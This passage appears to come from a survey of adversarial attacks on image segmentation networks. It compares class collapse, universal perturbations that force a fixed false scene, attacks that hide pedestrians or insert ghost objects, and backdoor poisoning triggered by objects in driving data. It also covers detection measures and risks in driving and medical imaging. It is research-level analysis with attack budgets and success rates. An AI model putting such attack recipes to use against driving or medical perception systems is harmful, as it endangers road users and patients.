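$$\text{class-wise} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})}$$

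$$\text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_n\sum_c \frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

Here $n$ runs over the $N$ images and $c$ over the $C$ classes. Suppose one photograph has a bird of 50,000 pixels and another has a bird of 500. If an attack erases only the small bird, the class-wise IoU for bird is still 99 percent, but the image-wise average is 50 percent.

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image and score. The table compares two adversarially trained networks on VOC: the smallest of Croce and colleagues' networks in that test, and a PSPNet trained entirely on images attacked with SegPGD.

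| Network and images | Accuracy on object pixels | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, clean | 86.39% | 72.09% | 74.07% |
| Croce and colleagues, attacked | 52.99% | 32.79% | 13.20% |
| PSPNet with SegPGD, clean | 38.46% | 23.27% | 36.10% |
| PSPNet with SegPGD, attacked | 9.06% | 5.88% | 13.31% |

After the attacks, the two networks have nearly equal image-wise scores, but their class-wise scores differ by a factor of more than five. Halmosi and colleagues attribute the gap to the first network's bias towards large objects and conclude that the second network mainly protects the background.

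A small bird that turns into background fits both reversion and spatial context, because background is the most frequent class and also surrounds the bird. The PSPNet results are evidence against complete reversion, which would have left every background pixel labeled as background. PSPNet's overall accuracy fell from 79.12 to 46.15 percent under attack. If background makes up 74 percent of the pixels and at least 9.06 percent of the object pixels stayed correct, at most about 59 percent of the background pixels can have kept their label.

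On Cityscapes, the combined attacks reduced the accuracy of standard PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks to 0.00 percent, and one of the ten attacks did so alone. Almost no road pixel was still labelled road, so these attacks cannot have turned scenes that contain road into all-road maps. The winning class, if there was one, was largely absent from the true scene.

### Empty masks in promptable segmentation

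Promptable models such as SAM3 segment an object that the user names, clicks on or encloses in a box. Each request is a two-class task in which every pixel is either object or background, so an empty mask is a collapse to background.

In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) made one noise pattern for many videos, with a budget of 10/255. SAM3's detector estimates the probability that the requested object is present, both in the frame as a whole and in particular places. The attack pushes these estimates towards 1 percent. It also disturbs the model's memory of earlier frames.

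| Data and prompt (SAM3, video) | mIoU before | mIoU after |
|---|---|---|
| SA-CO, text | 68.48% | 0.00% |
| YouTube, point | 85.29% | 6.29% |
| YouTube, box | 88.28% | 39.62% |

A score of 0.00 percent means the predicted masks had virtually no overlap with the objects. The masks cannot have covered the whole frame, because they would then have included the objects and scored above zero. They could have been either empty or in the wrong place, since both give an IoU of 0.

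Empty masks are the more likely explanation for text prompts, because the attack trains the noise to make the detector classify the object as absent. Zhou and colleagues also found that segmentation scores fell along with the detector's confidence under earlier attacks, but they do not report how many masks were empty. With box prompts, many masks were not empty. The average IoU was 39.62 percent, and an empty mask scores zero when the object is present, so at least 39.6 percent of the masks must have contained something if the object appears in every scored frame.

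Even if every mask were empty, that would be weak evidence for reversion to the frequent class. The attacker chose to make objects disappear, and the detector can remove an entire mask with one decision, so the attacker does not need to attack each pixel. Background is frequent in most masks, but these two facts explain the result without relying on its frequency.

### Competition between class names

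A class can also vanish without any attack on the image. Yan (2026), in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, studied open-vocabulary networks, which accept a list of class names as text. The network compares each pixel's features with a numerical representation of every name and assigns the pixel the class with the highest score. Yan trained the final stage on 171 classes and tested it on the 150 classes of ADE20K.

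Training raised the number of classes with an IoU below 1 percent from 12 to 51, and about half of the 51 received no pixels. Yan calls this collapse, but it differs from class collapse under attack because several classes remain and no single one has to fill the image. In at least 93 percent of cases, the pixels of a lost class went to a class with a similar name in the training list. For example, palm became tree and pool table became table.

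These losses had little to do with how often a name occurred in the pretraining data. On ADE20K, that frequency was no better than chance at predicting which classes would vanish, with an AuROC of 0.49. The similarity of a class's name to its nearest training name was a much better predictor, with an AuROC of 0.87. Frequency mattered more for the winning classes. Yan found that the classes that absorbed the most pixels tended to be central among the names and to cover large areas, but could not separate the two effects.

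In one experiment, removing the class sky from training raised mIoU on ADE20K from 20.5 to 46.9 percent. Yan attributes the gain to sky having taken pixels from other classes. If the 51 lost classes had stayed lost, the other 99 would have needed an average IoU of about 71 percent to reach that score, so removing sky probably revived many of the lost classes. This result is hard to reconcile with another experiment, in which Yan removed the names that attracted the most pixels and the collapse did not change, apparently because other names took their place.

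The class list can change the winner even when the image and the network stay the same. Adding one name similar to an existing one lowered the original class's IoU by 8.49 points. Renaming curtain as drape reduced its IoU from 54.9 to 21.6 percent, while renaming flag as banner raised its IoU from 0 to 28.5 percent. Anyone who attacks an open-vocabulary network should therefore check the clean map first, because if palm is missing after the attack, tree may have replaced it before the attack. Similar names may also make some classes strong runners-up under attack, though Yan's main experiments used unperturbed images.

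### Changing class frequencies in training

The most direct way to test reversion would be to change how often each class appears in training and then attack the resulting networks. The closest published comparison uses a whole-image classifier. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 on images attacked with PGD, once with the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset and once with a version in which a few classes have most of the images. During training, the network spread its predictions for attacked images evenly over the ten classes when the data was balanced, but assigned most attacked images to the frequent classes when it was not.

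The result is evidence that frequency matters, but most of the attacked images in the unbalanced set also belonged to frequent classes. Suppose class sizes fall by a constant factor from each class to the next, and the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. The three largest classes then supply 74 percent of the images. Even if every attack failed, most predictions would be for frequent classes. Attacking the same balanced test set in both cases would remove this problem.

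Later work on unbalanced data mainly examines which classes become less robust. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) trained simple two-class models with imbalances of 1, 2 and 5 to 1. Accuracy on the rare class fell as the imbalance grew, with more errors under attack after adversarial training than after ordinary training. With only two classes, every error on the rare class is a prediction of the frequent one, so the experiment cannot show whether a frequent class would be predicted more often than other wrong classes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) considers giving each class its own perturbation budget in training to counteract the imbalance. If that works, an adversarially trained network's effective prior may depend on these budgets as well as on the class frequencies.

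No published experiment seems to have varied pixel frequencies in segmentation training and then counted the winning classes under attack. Removing whole images would be a poor way to do it, because a street scene without road also lacks the usual cars and pavements. A cleaner method would keep every image but exclude a random nine tenths of the road pixels from the training loss. The network would still see the same scenes and shapes. In the earlier four-class example, the effective prior would change as follows:

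| Training | Road | Building | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One tenth of road pixels | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Researchers would train several networks from different random starting weights under each condition, because the winning class might vary between networks even with identical data. They would run the same untargeted attacks on the same test images and record the dominant class, its share of pixels and its entropy at each step. If reversion is correct, the winning class should change from road to building, with high entropy in both cases.

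A shared runner-up could produce the same change at some pixels. If a car pixel has equal evidence for every other class, its runner-up would also switch from road to building, because the prior is part of the prediction. Road pixels that resemble pavement would be a better test if the dataset has a pavement class. Their runner-up should remain pavement under both kinds of training, whereas under reversion these pixels would be classified as road in one case and building in the other.

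As a first test of whether dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, researchers could feed the same networks random noise images and count how often each label appears. If the classes that win under attack are also common on noise, and the same classes still win when the training frequencies change, region size would be a better explanation than the class prior.

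## How collapse differs from attacks that add or remove objects

Class collapse removes most of the structure from a label map. Other attacks replace the whole scene, hide every object of one class, or add objects that are not there, but the map still looks like an ordinary scene. In these attacks the attacker chooses the new labels, whereas a collapse can also result from an untargeted attack.

### A fixed false scene

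In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed a single noise pattern that makes a network return nearly the same street-scene segmentation for any photograph. Their target was the hand-made label map of one Cityscapes image. They averaged the gradient over all 2,975 training images and took 60 steps towards that target. They dropped a pixel from the loss once the network gave it the target label with more than 75 percent confidence, so that it would not compete with pixels that had not yet reached that threshold.

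They attacked an FCN-8s network and tested the noise on photographs they had not used to make it.

| Budget ε (0 to 255 scale) | Pixels that match the false scene |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 10 | 91.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% |

Part of the match would exist without noise, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Metzen and colleagues don't report how large the match is without noise.

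Buildings and fences from the false scene appear in the noise as horizontal and vertical edges. When the network receives only the noise, it predicts something close to the target. The attack therefore adds evidence for particular classes at particular places.

When an attack makes the model output one fixed scene, each map has a normal number of classes and regions, so no single map looks collapsed. As in collapse, however, the output no longer depends on the photograph. A map that stays the same from frame to frame would reveal the attack on a moving car, but not on a stationary surveillance camera. Metzen and colleagues imagine burglars robbing a jewellery shop while the surveillance system reports an empty scene. Xiao and colleagues used a similar target in 2018, a road without any cars.

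The same noise did not reproduce the false scene on another network, a PSPNet. It reduced the mIoU from 75.8 to 8.8 percent, but the overlap with the false scene was only 9.5 percent. An mIoU of 8.8 percent is too high for every image to have collapsed into the same class, but it is unknown what the maps looked like.

### Removing one class

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, by Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), describes how to hide all the people in a street scene. The target map is

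$$y^{target}_i = \begin{cases} y^{pred}_{n(i)} & \text{if } y^{pred}_i = \text{person} \\ y^{pred}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $n(i)$ is the pixel nearest to $i$ that has a label other than person. A pedestrian who stands on a pavement in front of a house turns partly into pavement and partly into building, and everything else keeps its predicted label. With a separate perturbation for each image and ε of about 10, the attack hid over 85 percent of the person pixels and preserved over 97 percent of the rest.

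Metzen and colleagues then looked for one noise pattern that hides people in any image. People cover so little of a street scene that an ordinary average loss mostly rewards the attacker for leaving the background alone. They therefore gave person pixels a weight of $\omega$ and all other pixels a weight of $1-\omega$:

| Weight ω | Person pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 41% | 96% |
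| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The noise in the last row also changes the predicted background. If people cover 1 percent of an image, it changes about 15 background pixels for every person pixel it hides. Metzen and colleagues admit that the resulting maps look uneven enough to raise suspicion on closer inspection. Perturbations made for a single image hid people and preserved the background almost perfectly.

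### Adding and moving objects

In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a second network to perturb each image, with a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They aimed to remove people and riders, insert false ones, or move them by doing both at once. The first number in each cell is the percentage of targeted pixels that took the intended label, and the second is the percentage of other pixels that kept their labels.

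| Dataset | Removal | Insertion | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7 / 91.4 | 91.3 / 92.8 | 67.7 / 88.7 |
| BDD100K | 66.6 / 97.1 | 68.7 / 92.5 | 66.5 / 90.6 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 68.4 / 96.4 | 78.7 / 88.6 | 56.1 / 85.4 |

Insertion changed more of its targeted pixels than removal on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect that inserting a person is easier because the network does not have to consider the surroundings. Success rates also depend on the attacker's resources. A perturbation network about twice the size of the attacked network raised the removal rate on Cityscapes to 96.3 percent.

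To remove people, Chen and colleagues gave each person pixel its second most likely label. This was quicker than looking up the nearest other region and had much the same effect. In their illustration, people near a wall became wall and people near a pavement became pavement. The runner-up class at a small object is thus often the class of the neighbouring region, so small objects are a poor place to distinguish the effect of a shared runner-up from that of spatial context. In one example, the removed people became building, car, pavement and road rather than a single class.

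### Errors planted in training

An attacker can cause the same kinds of error by tampering with the training images and labels to plant a backdoor. The network then works normally until a trigger, such as a small printed shape, appears in the scene.

*Poisoning the Pixels*, from March 2026, sorts these errors by which kind of class loses pixels and which kind gains them. "Background" here covers all stuff classes, such as road, sky and vegetation. The success rates are the lowest and highest among three networks trained on BDD100K.

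| Type | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Object to background | Car becomes road | 91–94% |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | 96–98% |
| Object to object | Car becomes person | 91–94% |
| Background to background | Pavement becomes road | 91–93% |

The attacker can also limit the error to a single object or certain conditions, such as only red cars. *ConSeg* (2025) uses an ordinary object as the trigger. When a motorbike is present, the model labels cars as road in about 94 percent of cases, even if the motorbike comes from a different dataset.

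For cars, the new class made little difference. *Poisoning the Pixels* tried eleven background classes, including sky and traffic light, and the success rate was between 91 and 94 percent for all of them. The original class mattered far more. The success rate was 94 percent for cars that became road, but 41 percent for riders and 1 percent for trains. The paper relates success to the similarity of the two classes' features. Trains are also rare, so the network probably had few poisoned examples to learn from. Because the network learned these errors from false labels, they do not show which class an unpoisoned network would choose under attack.

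The four types do not describe the shape of the resulting map. Despite its name, a "background to object" change can remove structure. If all the road becomes car, the real cars on it merge with their surroundings and their outlines disappear.

### A 6 by 6 grid

A grid of 36 pixels, all background except for a 3 by 3 object in one corner, makes the differences in shape easy to count. Two pixels that share a side and have different labels form a label boundary. Pixels of the same class belong to the same region if a chain of shared sides connects them, so contact at a corner does not count. On the clean map, the object has three boundaries along each of its two inner sides, six in all. The APSR column assumes that the clean map is correct.

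| Map | Regions | Boundaries | Largest-class share | APSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 6 | 75% | 0% |
| Collapse to background | 1 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Collapse to an absent class | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| False 2 by 2 object in the interior | 3 | 14 | 64% | 11% |
| False 3 by 3 object in the opposite corner | 4 | 12 | 50% | 25% |
| Object moved to the opposite corner | 2 | 6 | 75% | 50% |
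| The two labels exchanged | 2 | 6 | 75% | 100% |
| All but four separate object pixels erased | 5 | 12 | 89% | 14% |

Collapse removes boundaries and regions, while a false object adds them. The 2 by 2 object shares no side with the first object or the image border, so all eight of its outer sides become new boundaries. The false 3 by 3 object also splits the background into two blocks that touch only at a corner, which makes four regions.

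The APSR does not capture this difference because it counts wrong pixels regardless of their new labels or positions. At 25 percent, the grid may have lost its only object or gained a second one. At 100 percent, it may have a single label throughout, or the same outlines as before with different labels. Xiao and colleagues included a target that preserves the outlines but shifts every class number by a constant, so no pixel keeps its correct label.

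A low APSR is just as ambiguous. Maag and Fischer found comparatively small values for the attack that deletes one class, because it is meant to leave most of the segmentation unchanged. A weak attack could produce the same value, and so could a complete collapse to a class that already covered nearly all of the image.

Reporting separate success rates for the pixels an attack should change and those it should preserve solves part of the problem, and Nakka and Salzmann also do this. An untargeted attack on the whole image aims to change every pixel, so it has none to preserve.

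The structural counts also miss errors in position. Moving the object leaves all three counts unchanged, although half the pixels are wrong. The counts need to be reported with a table of how many pixels changed from each class to each other class, and with the positions of those pixels.

### Where the cases overlap

Erasing the only object in an image is also a collapse to background. The better name depends on the object's size. The object in the grid covers a quarter of the image, so its loss is substantial enough to call a collapse. "Removal" describes the result more usefully for objects as small as the VOC birds that Halmosi and colleagues' attacks erased, because hardly any pixels change label.

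An incomplete collapse can look like the addition of objects. In the last row of the table, only the four corner pixels of the object survive. The map has twice as many boundaries as the clean one and more regions than either map with a false object, but its largest-class share of 89 percent still indicates collapse. On real images, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* describes pixels near object boundaries as easier to affect than those in stable areas. A large object might therefore shrink from the outside and leave only its core, though other patterns of fragments are possible.

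The same noise can remove nearly all of a model's masks on one image and add false ones on another. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without naming their classes. They attacked only its image encoder, which turns a photograph into numerical features, using a loss that pushes those features as far as possible from the originals and specifies no mask. When they added one universal noise pattern of 8/255 to many photographs, SAM usually returned almost no masks, but sometimes it returned many small ones that matched no object.

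When prompted with a box, SAM produced some masks that covered the part of the box outside the object, much like the exchanged labels in the grid. For single-point prompts, Croce and Hein report that the universal noise reduced the average IoU from 59.86 to 11.24 percent. Any of these failures could produce that score.

In other attacks, the attacker chooses whether objects are added, enlarged or removed. *Attack-SAM* (2023) enlarges an object's mask until it covers the entire image. In *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model*, Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024) try to cut large regions into a grid of fragments and expand small regions into larger ones within the same image. A rise in the number of regions could then hide the loss of the small ones. By 2026, Zhou and colleagues had used universal noise to suppress requested objects in SAM3 videos.

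### Studies that measure boundaries

No study of attacked segmentation seems to have counted regions. The closest structural measure is in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Its detector marks a segmentation edge wherever neighbouring pixels have different classes, as in the grid. It then compares the edges from the segmentation, the photograph and an estimated depth map in pairs, using structural similarity, a score for how alike two images are in small patches. If at least two of the three pairs score too low, the detector reports an attack.

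The similarity score drops both when edges disappear and when false ones appear, so a low score does not distinguish collapse from insertion. It can also drop when the label map is correct, because noise adds edges to the photograph. On Cityscapes, at a perturbation strength of 4, the detector flagged 99 percent of images with random Gaussian noise and 100 percent of those attacked with FGSM. Klingner and colleagues also warn that a check on the whole image may miss local changes, such as one missing pedestrian, and suggest applying the check to patches. For detecting collapse, it would be more informative to count image edges without a label boundary separately from label boundaries without an image edge.

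Medical studies often measure the distance between outlines. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on six networks using three-dimensional scans. It reports the Dice score, which measures overlap as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, and HD95, the 95th percentile of the distances between the predicted and true surfaces. The results on BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal CT scans, are averages over the six networks.

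| Attack | Fall in Dice | Rise in HD95 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 41.3 | 74.8 |
| VAFA, which alters the scan's frequency content | 56.2 | 64.8 |

PGD reduced the overlap less but increased the surface distance (HD95) more. False patches of organ far from the real one would explain this. So would a prediction that shrinks to a small piece at one end of the organ, because the rest of the true surface is then far from any predicted surface. If the organ vanishes completely from the prediction, there is no predicted surface to measure from and HD95 depends on a software convention, so it is a poor measure of total collapse.

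*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) directly attacks the boundaries predicted by a network that detects edges in photographs. Its targets include no edges, edges everywhere, and the inverse of the correct edge map. The first two are the extremes of removing and adding structure, but the study evaluates every variant with the same F-score, which combines missed and false edges in one number.

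### Consequences for driving and medicine

How easily an error is noticed depends on what a normal map looks like. Hardly any street photograph contains only one class, so a person would spot a collapsed map at a glance, and software could detect it by checking the share of pixels in the largest class. Chen and colleagues likewise say that ordinary segmentation attacks often do obvious damage. A collapse can still be dangerous before anyone reacts, because a map labeled entirely as road shows no obstacles and one labeled entirely as building shows nowhere to drive.

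Removing a pedestrian is harder to notice than a collapse because the rest of the street looks right. The largest class's share of the map barely changes, and a person would have to compare the map with the photograph to see the error. Comparing frames could help if the pedestrian disappears suddenly, but not if the noise hides that person from the start.

A false object has the opposite effect and may make the car brake unnecessarily. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) demonstrates this with road-like patterns that cause "ghost" objects in three-dimensional object detection, a related task that locates objects instead of labelling pixels. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tests both suppressing and adding boundaries in systems that draw road boundaries. Its attack suppressed 57.7 percent of boundary detections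 and was the only method tested that injected false boundaries. The changes imitate plausible features of a street, so looking at the photograph would not always expose the attack. Two vision-language models judged 80 to 84 percent of the altered images realistic, compared with 28 to 52 percent for PGD.

Checking whether predictions agree between overlapping crops can detect an attack even when the wrong segmentation map looks plausible. Xiao and colleagues found that this test detected attacks with uniform and patterned target maps about equally well, but they did not test it on attacks that remove a single pedestrian.

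In medicine, a uniform map may look normal, because a network that marks only tumours should output all background for a healthy patient. An attack that erases a small tumour changes few pixels and leaves nothing strange in the map, so the reader can notice the error only by finding the tumour in the scan. If the network outlined organs instead, a missing liver would be obvious.

False structure can likewise be absurd or convincing. In *Adversarial Heart Attack* (2021), an attack made a network outline a heart symbol in place of the heart on chest X-rays, a shape any radiologist would reject. The attack's target map left the other structures correct. The predicted maps fitted the symbol closely at a noise level of 0.02, about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) had already produced convincing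 false outlines of skin lesions and of the optic disc, which doctors examine for signs of glaucoma. A slightly enlarged disc or a lesion with a believable edge would pass any check for uniformity, and a doctor might well accept it.
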